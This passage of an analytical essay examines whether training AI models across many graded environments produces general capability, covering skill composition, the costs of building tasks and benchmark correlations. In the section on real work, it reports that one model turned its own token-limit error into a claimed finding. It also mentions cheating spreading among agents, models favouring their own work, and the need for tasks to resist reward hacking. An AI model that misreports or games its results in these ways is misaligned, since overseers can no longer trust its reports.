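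*Agent-World* (2026) tested the effect of training in up to almost 2,000 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 per cent with no training environments to 38.5 per cent with all of them. The score on one web-search test rose from 7 to 47 per cent. Performance rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500. It rose more slowly from 500 to 2,000, although this last step added three times as many environments as all the earlier ones together.

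*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally.

These curves have two possible explanations. A larger set of training environments is more likely to include one that closely resembles the test. Wide practice could also teach a model how to work out an unfamiliar environment for itself. Only the second would produce generality that extends to tasks unlike any in training. Diminishing returns fit the first explanation somewhat better, since new environments increasingly repeat what the model has already practised. *EnvFactory* suggests that this overlap explains its own results.

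The tests don't separate the two explanations well, because both the training and the tests consist largely of using software tools. A stronger experiment would leave one kind of environment out of training and measure whether performance there kept improving as training included more environments of other kinds. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a related case for varying the rules, the feedback and the ways of acting, because an agent that practises more tasks under one set of rules may only get better at working under those rules. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the grid-world agent's failure in the online shop illustrates the problem well.

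Variety in training problems sometimes matters more than quantity. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model practised on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds, such as predicting a program's output or finding inputs that break it. It did better on mathematics tests than a model that practised on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and it solved more contest problems when allowed ten attempts. The artificial problems covered more kinds of reasoning, but they also differed from the contest problems in other ways.

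### Practising steps and practising sequences

Transfer requires a skill to work somewhere new, while composition also requires the model to use one skill's result as the starting point for another. Models trained on the skills separately often don't learn to do this.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simple operations on data to test whether separately trained skills add up. In a single-operation task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Positions start at zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, the model might then have to delete the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. A program checks only the final list.

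One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of updates. The first copy got better at single operations but improved little, or not at all, on sequences. The second improved on both. He, Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other models, and in a small test that required a model to make several calls to software tools.

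They also varied what made the sequences difficult. Sequences that repeated one operation were hard mainly because they were long. Sequences that switched between inserting and deleting were harder, and the copy trained on single operations did about as badly on them as the untrained model, regardless of the number of switches. The hardest tasks split a calculation into branches and merged the results later, so the model had to retrieve a result from much earlier. On these tasks, the score of the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

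Training on sequences gives a model more operations to practise in each attempt, which could explain part of its advantage. Extra practice can't explain the advantage on branching tasks, because every version of the model was already close to perfect on the separate operations, and the difficulty was in combining them. The accuracy of sequence-trained models also fell sharply on longer branching problems, and sequence training helped only modestly when a new task required an operation the model had never practised.

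### How small errors multiply

A model that scores 95 per cent on each separate skill can still fail most tasks that use 20 of them in a row. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the result, its chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

Steps are often harder in a sequence than when practised alone, because earlier steps produce unfamiliar starting points. If this lowered accuracy on each step from 95 to 85 per cent, the chance of completing a 20-step sequence would fall from 36 to 4 per cent.

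He, Li and colleagues prove a bound that covers both effects:

probability of failing the sequence ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on the single steps it practised. C, the coverage factor, measures how poorly that practice matches the situations in a sequence of T steps. If they match exactly, C equals T. In that case, a 20-step sequence with a 0.5 per cent error rate per step fails at most 10 per cent of the time.

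Suppose instead that one kind of situation makes up 10 per cent of the steps in real sequences but only 1 per cent of the practice. C is then at least 20 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 200, and the average error on single steps would have to be 0.05 per cent to guarantee the same 10 per cent failure rate. If a situation never occurs in practice, no score on the separate steps can guarantee a low failure rate on real sequences. The branching tasks have this problem because several operations may be ready at once, and single-operation practice never requires the model to handle that.

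The proof also shows why training on sequences helps with single steps. Every sequence starts with a single step, and a model that often got that step wrong would rarely complete the sequence.

The bound is the worst case, and a model can do better by catching its mistakes. If it errs on 5 per cent of steps but repairs four out of five errors, the remaining error rate is 1 per cent and its chance of completing 20 steps rises to 82 per cent. How well separate skills add up therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to check its work as it goes.

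Long tasks are still hard for much stronger models. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) produced harder versions of existing agent benchmarks, partly by adding work that later steps depend on. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 86.67 to 28.57 per cent, and all the other models tested also did worse. A fall of that size could happen even if the model had every skill it needed, because a model that succeeded 87 per cent of the time on each of nine independent tasks would complete all nine only about 28 per cent of the time. Smaller models in the study improved more when trained on examples from the harder versions than on those from the originals.

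### Learning to combine

The third premise requires that practising some combinations of skills helps a model with the rest, because there are too many to practise separately. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring order. Several experiments have found that practice does carry over in this way.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 operations on strings of letters. One removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "tnlp". Each operation had a meaningless name, such as func_16, and later problems gave only the name, so the model had to remember what the operation did.

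The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on combinations of two operations. They tested it on combinations of operations that this second stage hadn't used. Accuracy on three nested operations rose from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on four from 1 to 15 per cent. When the second stage used only single operations, the model reached about 90 per cent on those but stayed near zero on three or more. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-operation problems didn't help much either, and accuracy on three operations never exceeded 2.6 per cent.

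Before practising combinations, the model's mistakes usually came from ignoring part of the problem or misreading how the operations fitted together. Afterwards it stopped ignoring the combination, and most of its failures came from getting an individual operation wrong. With 90 per cent accuracy on each operation and independent errors, it would get three in a row right about 73 per cent of the time. It managed only about 30 per cent, perhaps partly because the output of one operation can be a longer or stranger string than any the model had practised on.

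The ability to combine skills carried over to a different task, the number game Countdown. Practice with combined string operations raised the model's accuracy with three numbers from 17 to 35 per cent, although it had never practised combinations in Countdown with reinforcement learning. This worked only if the model had already learned the basic skills of Countdown, and a version without them failed completely despite the same practice with strings. In the experiment with invented biographies, combining skills also depended on skills learned earlier.

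Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used similar string operations to compare the two kinds of practice. A model that had studied worked examples with three operations scored 4.8 per cent when tested on four. Reinforcement learning on separate components raised its accuracy to 14.8 per cent, while the same amount of training on combinations instead raised it to 42.6 per cent. When they left a third of the operations out of reinforcement learning and later restored them, practising the missing operations separately did not help much with deeper problems, and the model had to practise them in combination.

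String operations are far from ordinary reasoning, so Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked real mathematics problems together in *Composition-RL*. In one example, the combined problem defines X as the answer to the first problem, which is 7. It then replaces a number in the second problem with Y and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to find Y, and its final answer is still checked against the second problem's answer key.

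The next table compares training on single skills or problems with training on combinations. In every row, the test combined more parts than the model had practised together during reinforcement learning.

| Test | Trained on single skills or problems | Trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Three string operations, after practice with two | near 0% | about 30% |
| Four string operations, after practice with three | 14.8% | 42.6% |
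| Three linked mathematics problems, after practice with two (4-billion-parameter model) | 40.3% | 69.4% |

The mathematics model started much higher, presumably because ordinary mathematics problems already require several steps and its earlier training included many such problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved on three linked problems, by 10 to 27 points.

Training on the combined problems also made the models better at ordinary ones, raising average scores on six benchmarks by 3.3 to 10.5 points. The benefit came from having to find the first answer and then use it. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse after training on prompts containing two unrelated problems than after training on the original problems, and telling it the value of X removed the benefit.

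This could also help with a practical problem in RLVR. After a few dozen updates, the 4-billion-parameter model was solving more than half of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, so it learned nothing more from them. In principle, linking problems in pairs could produce up to 144 million new ones, each with a known answer. People still have to supply the original problems, but a program can keep making harder ones from them.

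Linking problems from different subjects worked better than simply mixing them. The average score was 28.1 per cent after training on mathematics alone, 26.8 per cent with a mixture of physics and mathematics problems, and 32.6 per cent with physics problems linked to mathematics problems. With the linked problems, the model also improved in law, engineering and chemistry. The linked set was larger, which may explain some of the gain, but linking also scored 2.7 points higher than mixing in a smaller experiment with problems from several sciences.

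In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest the models failed because their training had left out the combined problems.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. It found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to link calculations together, but only if the model had first seen two-part worked examples. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills. The results may differ because practice started at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that had two operations, which a model could sometimes get right by chance or from general experience. *Select and Improve* started with problems that had three to five parts, and a model that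 fails every attempt gets no signal to learn from. If this explanation is right, a trainer could supply either a few worked examples or easier starting problems.

The structure of a problem also affects how hard it is for a model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned Countdown. The model learned to solve larger problems and produced kinds of expression it had never practised. It mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)). Two problems that use the same arithmetic can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, which is one way jagged capability can arise.

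### Coordinating many specialists

If one model can't combine all its skills, a group of models might. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would probably take the form of many services instead of a single agent. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and other services would develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything people wanted done, even though no single system could.

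Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service analyses the ground, another designs the structure and a third checks the design for weaknesses. If no existing service can read the city's handwritten soil records, a development service gathers examples, trains one that can and adds it to the collection. The collection gets better at building services without any one of them rewriting itself. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement, and it counts as recursive self-improvement in the sense used here if the whole collection is treated as the system.

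Drexler also separated the ability to learn from competence. A talented child can learn almost anything but can't yet design a bridge, while a bridge-design program may be excellent at its job but unable to learn another. A large collection of services would have broad competence, and it would also be general in the stronger sense, which includes unfamiliar tasks, if it could develop a missing service quickly enough. That depends on the earlier premises, since the development service needs some way to grade the new one.

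*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to present-day agents. It describes "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a group of agents that have complementary skills and tools and can delegate work to one another, though no single agent has general intelligence. The researchers argue that a powerful general model may be too expensive to use for every task, so companies have a reason to use cheaper specialists where they are good enough. Their main concern is safety, because general ability that comes from the connections between agents could arise without any one developer building it, and tests of the separate agents might miss it.

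Both proposals need something to coordinate the specialists. The builder in the shower example doesn't need to know how to solder a pipe, but must know that the job involves water and electricity, which specialist should go first and whether the work is finished. On an unfamiliar job, these decisions are much of the difficulty. A coordinator that could make them well in every field would need a good deal of general intelligence, and the specialists would mainly save it time and money.

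Errors also compound along a chain of specialists, as they do along a chain of steps. If each of 20 agents passes on correct work 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks it, the whole job succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Independent reviewers could catch many of the errors, but agents built on the same few models may miss the same ones. Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another, as they did in the experiments where accepted cheating spread through a team.

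Events since 2019 count partly against Drexler's picture. The leading laboratories now sell a small number of general models that translate, program and analyse documents, rather than thousands of separately trained services. Within a single network, learning one skill sometimes improves another, and a customer with an unusual task doesn't have to find the right service. But companies use copies of these models in different roles, with different instructions and tools. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came from thousands of such agents, although they worked in one field and people directed some of the search.

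Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, show that a model can learn to do part of the coordinating itself. A harness is the program around a model that controls what information the model sees and what it can do. In their harness, the main model writes a short program that cuts a long document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers, so the main model doesn't read the document directly. To count the spam messages in a huge file, for example, it can have the copies label small batches and then add up the results.

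After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. For one task, it trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. The same model without the harness did at least as well on many of the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The division of labour also carried over between subjects, as a system that had learned to find similar writing styles became better at finding similar mathematics problems.

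Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the input each copy receives. A file 64 times as long is unfamiliar as a whole, but each batch still resembles the ones from training. Errors also do less damage than in a chain, because a mistake in one batch doesn't affect the labels in the next. The advantage was largest on tasks that split up this way. Another harness also gave work to copies of the model, but training with it often produced plans that stopped working on longer files, such as always reading a fixed number of sections.

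This is good evidence that a model can learn how to divide up work and reuse the method. It doesn't test patchwork AGI, because the workers were all copies of one general model and the tasks were mostly long versions of things it could already do. A proper test would give differently trained specialists jobs that none could do alone and for which nobody had written a plan in advance, then compare them with one general model at equal cost.

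### Which kind of stacking holds up

The strongest evidence is that one model can learn many graded tasks without losing much of what it learned before. A laboratory that keeps adding environments should therefore get a model that can do more and more things. That may be enough for a forecaster who mainly cares whether a model can do many valuable tasks.

A collection of separately trained skills isn't enough for general intelligence, which includes handling unfamiliar tasks. Training on one task can improve performance on others, but the effect is strong only when the tasks share a procedure, and the experiments with thousands of environments have mostly tested one broad kind of work. Training models to combine skills looks more promising. Models don't reliably learn to do this by practising each skill separately, but they can learn it from a modest number of combinations and then apply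 it to combinations they have never seen. The third premise is therefore more plausible for training that deliberately links tasks than for training that only adds more tasks.

Nearly all of the controlled experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models may combine skills with less help, and the proofs of open mathematical problems show that they can do it very well in at least one field. But larger models still need the component skills. In the Countdown experiment, a model that had learned to combine skills still failed completely when it lacked the basic skills of the game. A system could therefore be very good at combining skills and still be unable to do a job because its training left out one necessary skill.

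## Estimating how much the trained tasks leave uncovered

When a laboratory finds that a model lacks a skill, it can often build a training environment for that skill and close the gap. The gap objection is that this process still does not lead to general intelligence. Even if a laboratory can teach a model any skill that someone names, a particular job may need many skills at once, and the laboratory might never have a model with all of them.

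To answer the objection, researchers would therefore have to show that few jobs still include a skill the model lacks, or that the model can learn missing skills as it works. Showing that it has learned one more skill isn't enough.

### How missing skills add up

Suppose a job needs 20 skills, and the chance that training has covered any one of them is 95 per cent, independently of the rest. The chances multiply as they do for a chain of 20 steps, so the model has every skill it needs for only 36 per cent of such jobs. If the chance for each skill rises to 99 per cent, the share of jobs rises to 82 per cent. Jobs that need more skills are much harder to cover:

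| Skills the job needs | Jobs fully covered if training covers 95% of skills | 99% of skills | 99.9% of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

A missing skill is harder to overcome than an unreliable step. A model that gets a step right 95 per cent of the time may succeed if it tries again, but one that has never learned to read a wiring diagram will fail at every job that requires it, however often it tries.

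Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. A model that can't handle one kind of bookkeeping probably struggles with other kinds too, so its missing skills may be concentrated in certain jobs. Suppose training covers 99 per cent of the skills in half of all jobs and 91 per cent in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but the model now has every skill for 82 per cent of the first half and 15 per cent of the second, or 48 per cent of all jobs. If training instead covered either all of a job's skills or none of them, with the same average, the model would have every skill for 95 per cent of jobs.

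If the model lacked one of the 20 skills needed for each job, average coverage would still be 95 per cent, but the model could not do any job completely. Something like this is quite plausible, because most jobs require knowledge of a particular workplace, such as how a hospital keeps its records, that no outside trainer has. With average coverage of 95 per cent, the model could therefore do anywhere from none to 95 per cent of jobs completely.

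These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a complete list of the skills in each job. A job counts as uncovered even if the model lacks only one skill and a person could easily supply it. That is reasonable for judging whether AI can work without people, but it understates how useful a model with a few gaps would be.

### What it costs to cover a task

Barber and Denain's article for Epoch AI's newsletter draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that sell them training environments. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, but the industry now also builds copies of office software and websites. A task in a copy of a spreadsheet program might be to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming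 environment often holds just one, such as fixing a known bug in a software project saved in the state where that bug makes its tests fail.

The article gives these prices:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
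| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Mechanize, a company that makes programming tasks, estimated the computing cost. For example, 320 attempts of half a million tokens each would cost about that much at $15 per million tokens.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if the company bought nothing else. The sum is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

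Quality control may limit the supply of tasks more than money does. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. A task must resist reward hacking, and the model must sometimes succeed at it. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and a laboratory has to keep buying new ones even in fields it has already covered.

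Mechanize says that one engineer is responsible for each task, which typically takes about a week to make. The engineer usually starts from a specific mistake that current models make. For example, a model might add a feature to a multilingual website but write the new text in only one language. The engineer then sets a programming job that exposes this weakness and writes a grader that combines ordinary tests with a list of points for another AI to check.

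Most of the week goes to correcting the grader and reading records of the attempts, to check that the model failed because it lacked the skill and not because the task was flawed. In one flawed task, the model had instructions to put its finished work on the project's "main branch". It made its own copy of the project and put the work on that copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original project, so it gave the model zero regardless of how good the work was.

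Mechanize has about 35 staff, so even if everyone finished a task a week for 50 weeks, the company would make only 1,750 tasks a year. That week already reflects considerable automation, since the company's engineers direct AI agents to write most of the code. The method also covers only failures that someone has noticed. It works well in programming, where the engineers use the models all day, but in most other jobs nobody is looking this closely for failures.

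### A dilemma about learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the effort spent training models in individual skills is a sign that general intelligence is not close. People learn on the job, without first rehearsing every piece of software they might use. If models will soon do the same, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless. If they won't, no amount of advance training will prepare them for everything a job requires, so general intelligence is further away.

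Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. The AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that the training would have to suit the way this one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need more training of its own. Employers value people partly because they don't need a special training programme for every such task. In the earlier calculation, this is the bad case, where nearly every job needs a few skills that the training didn't cover, and those skills differ from one workplace to the next.

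He sets a demanding standard for general intelligence, suggesting a system that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. If each job needed 20 independent skills, training would have to cover 99.7 per cent of all skills to meet that standard. He still expects such a system within a decade or two because he thinks models will eventually learn on the job.

The laboratories' spending on training skills in advance shows that models need this training today, but it is weak evidence of how long they will need it. Patel takes the spending as a hint that the laboratories expect models to go on generalising poorly. But a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years could still profit from selling a good spreadsheet agent now. A laboratory that had competitors and didn't know when better learning would arrive would probably spend the money anyway.

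Another reply is that an AI developer has to train a skill only once for every copy of the model to have it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. If a developer spends $300,000 on a replica of an office program for training, and a million people use the resulting skill, the replica costs 30 cents per person. A task based on one laboratory's slides might cost $2,000 to write and $2,400 to train on, and only that laboratory would benefit. Sharing can therefore make common skills almost universal but leave local ones uncovered.

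Patel also considers whether laboratories could use this training to build an AI researcher first, which would then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that the system would only have to speed up ordinary research. If AI did all the programming and helped to analyse experiments, the reader suggests, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3. This reply seems reasonable, since a system doesn't have to learn like a child to help researchers build one that does, but it leaves open whether AI can speed up research that much.

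The dilemma's main weakness is that it treats learning on the job as something models either have or lack. Patel himself expects it to improve gradually, with a first version soon and human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years after that. During that period, training in advance and learning on the job would complement each other. A new employee who already knows the standard software has much less to learn in the first week, and the same would be true of a model.

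According to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game used as a test. This counts against the claim that models must rehearse every skill during training. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear result, and the player can start again, so it's much easier to learn from than a week in an unfamiliar office.

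### Letting AI write the tasks

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI in online forums, suggests a way round the dilemma. Models might not need to learn as people do if AI could create RLVR tasks automatically. For instance, a model working through a textbook may find points it can't yet explain. It could turn some of these into graded problems and train on them, and would then be able to find harder ones. At each stage, it must be able to state a problem and check an answer before it can solve the problem reliably. Nesov calls this a "prosaic" form of recursive self-improvement because the model would gain skills without changing how it learns.

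Nesov estimates that there is enough computing power for about a billion such tasks. A gigawatt of computing costs roughly $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 300 trillion tokens. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a task uses 320,000 tokens, and the budget covers about 940 million tasks. Paying people even $200 to write each task would cost nearly $190 billion, so a laboratory could use this much computing only if AI wrote most of the tasks.

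The estimate depends heavily on the tasks being short. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, the same $3 billion covers only 1.25 million tasks, and people could write them for between $250 million and $2.5 billion. Cheaper task-writing would therefore help with long, realistic tasks, but computing would soon become the larger expense.

The method could also work after release if many AI agents carried it out together. The reader's comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines thousands of copies of a model at work, reporting which missing skills are holding them back. Other copies build environments for those skills, and the next version trains in them. The model might need a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but it could still learn sooner if tens of thousands of copies were gathering that experience. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't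 work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

The main objection to Nesov in the online discussion is that setting up an environment is a narrow skill only for someone who already knows the field. Some of the work is the same in every field, such as noticing that a training run has become unstable. But someone also has to choose the right lessons from experience, and notice when a model is scoring well because of a quirk in the environment that won't exist in real work. Unless the field has a simple and exact measure of success, both tasks require knowledge of the field.

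The macrophage example supports this objection. Any model can generate the question "Is this dot a macrophage?", but training on it requires correctly labelled slides. A model that doesn't already recognise macrophages would need a biologist or a separate laboratory test to provide the labels. Nesov is right that a model can set problems it can't solve, but it must also grade the answers, and the self-grading experiments suggest that it can't do so reliably without some outside check.

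Nesov's critic still thought the general picture was plausible, but expected the supply of computing to limit it. The critic also pointed out that training the first AI in a skill costs far more than using one that already has it. Later systems might therefore pass work to specialists, much as in Drexler's collection of services, instead of learning everything themselves.

Programming shows how far automation has gone in a field where work is easy to check. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that take a known bug in a software project, build an environment in which the program runs, and write a script that reports whether an attempted fix works. The researchers tried this on about 3,900 proposed code changes in four programming languages. The agents started with real bugs and fixes that people had already found, which supplied much of the necessary expertise.

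Elsewhere, people still seem to buy expertise one field at a time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, made with the help of 14 specialist companies. Benchmark makers have to be especially careful, so training tasks may need less specialist help. A stronger test of Nesov's proposal would be to have AI build environments in a field that neither it nor its developers know well, train a model in them, and ask experts in that field to judge the model's work.

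### Uneven results on real work

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how some of these gaps look in practice. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

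The models did better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

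*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. The models tended to settle for their first attempt at research tasks, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference would be a serious weakness in a model that had to write and grade its own training tasks.

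A model can score 82 per cent without finishing any tasks, just as 95 per cent coverage can leave most jobs incomplete, because a task is finished only when every requirement is met. If each task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 82 per cent of the time would finish only 2 per cent of tasks, while one at 97 per cent would finish slightly more than half. Models could therefore improve for a long time without being able to take over any tasks, then become able to take over many within a short period.

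The finding that models completed none of the tasks also slightly understates what they can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Removing solved tasks is sensible in a test of what remains, but the test therefore doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work models already do. The tasks also come from a single research group.

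Other results are just as uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best overall score on the 11-field benchmark, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. A person who plays that well would normally also recognise when an apparent discovery was only the effect of a badly set token limit.

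### Why scores rise together

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models by their scores on each of 17 benchmarks (15 by another count on the same page) and compared the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

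Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation in scores. That combination accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

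It is tempting to conclude that a model's skills all come from one general ability, so that training in one field improves the rest. But scores would also rise together if skills didn't transfer at all. Suppose a laboratory trains each new model on more mathematics and more law, and neither subject helps with the other:

| Model | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 |
| Second | 50 | 45 |
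| Third | 60 | 55 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 |

The rank correlation is exactly 1 because the laboratory improved both subjects every time. Competing laboratories could produce the same pattern by working on the same subjects. Some of them also buy the same environments, since companies often sell a task to several customers.

Epoch AI warns that release dates and training compute strongly affect its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common. Models have become more capable in general, including at the longer software tasks that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. To find out whether transfer caused this improvement, researchers have to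 train a model on some tasks and test it on others, as Xi and colleagues did.

The correlations don't show where a model's remaining gaps are, either. They compare models with each other, and a better model may have fewer gaps in every field. The coverage calculation depends on how the gaps are distributed within a single model. If the best model lacks only 1 per cent of skills, those skills might all belong to a few jobs, or most jobs might need one of them. Coverage would differ greatly between these two cases, even if the benchmark rankings were identical.

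A general score can miss large differences in how well models do particular work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, but Hong found them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

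## Judging tasks that have no quick or objective grade

On Epoch AI's own work, the models did worst on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding which finding in an article matters. Nobody has an answer key for such decisions. The other main objection to the argument is that much important work lacks one too. A laboratory may know which skill a model lacks, and be willing to pay for practice, but have no score to train it on.

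### Why a grade may be missing

Grades are missing for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Obstacle | Example | Possible substitute for a grade |
|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives late | Choosing trees for a forest that will be ready to fell in 40 years | Predicting past events whose outcomes are on record |
| Experts disagree | Deciding which of two short stories is better | A list of criteria, or a model trained on many people's preferences |
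| Checking costs more than doing | Making sure a summary of 3,000 pages of court records omits nothing important | Checking parts of the work separately |
| The result depends on how people react | Setting the price of a new magazine | Simulated customers, then real ones |

Many jobs run into several obstacles at once. A new restaurant owner waits months to learn whether the business makes money, gets conflicting advice about the menu, and depends on customers who haven't seen the place yet. Some obstacles are more permanent than others. Someone may find an easier way to check the court summary, and the trees will eventually grow, but two readers with different tastes may never agree about the stories.

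### Turning judgement into a checklist

When a task has no answer key, researchers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model in medicine and science. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

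A training step works like this:

1. Before training, a stronger AI model reads the reference answer and writes a rubric for the question.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. A judge, which is another AI model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards with their average and adjusts the model, just as in RLVR.

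Suppose answer A recommends the safe dose and explains why, but shows no arithmetic. Answer B does the arithmetic and then recommends all 780 mEq. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, the two would score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
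| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Only the calculation |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says the condition is severe and needs care | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Warns against correcting the acidity too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |

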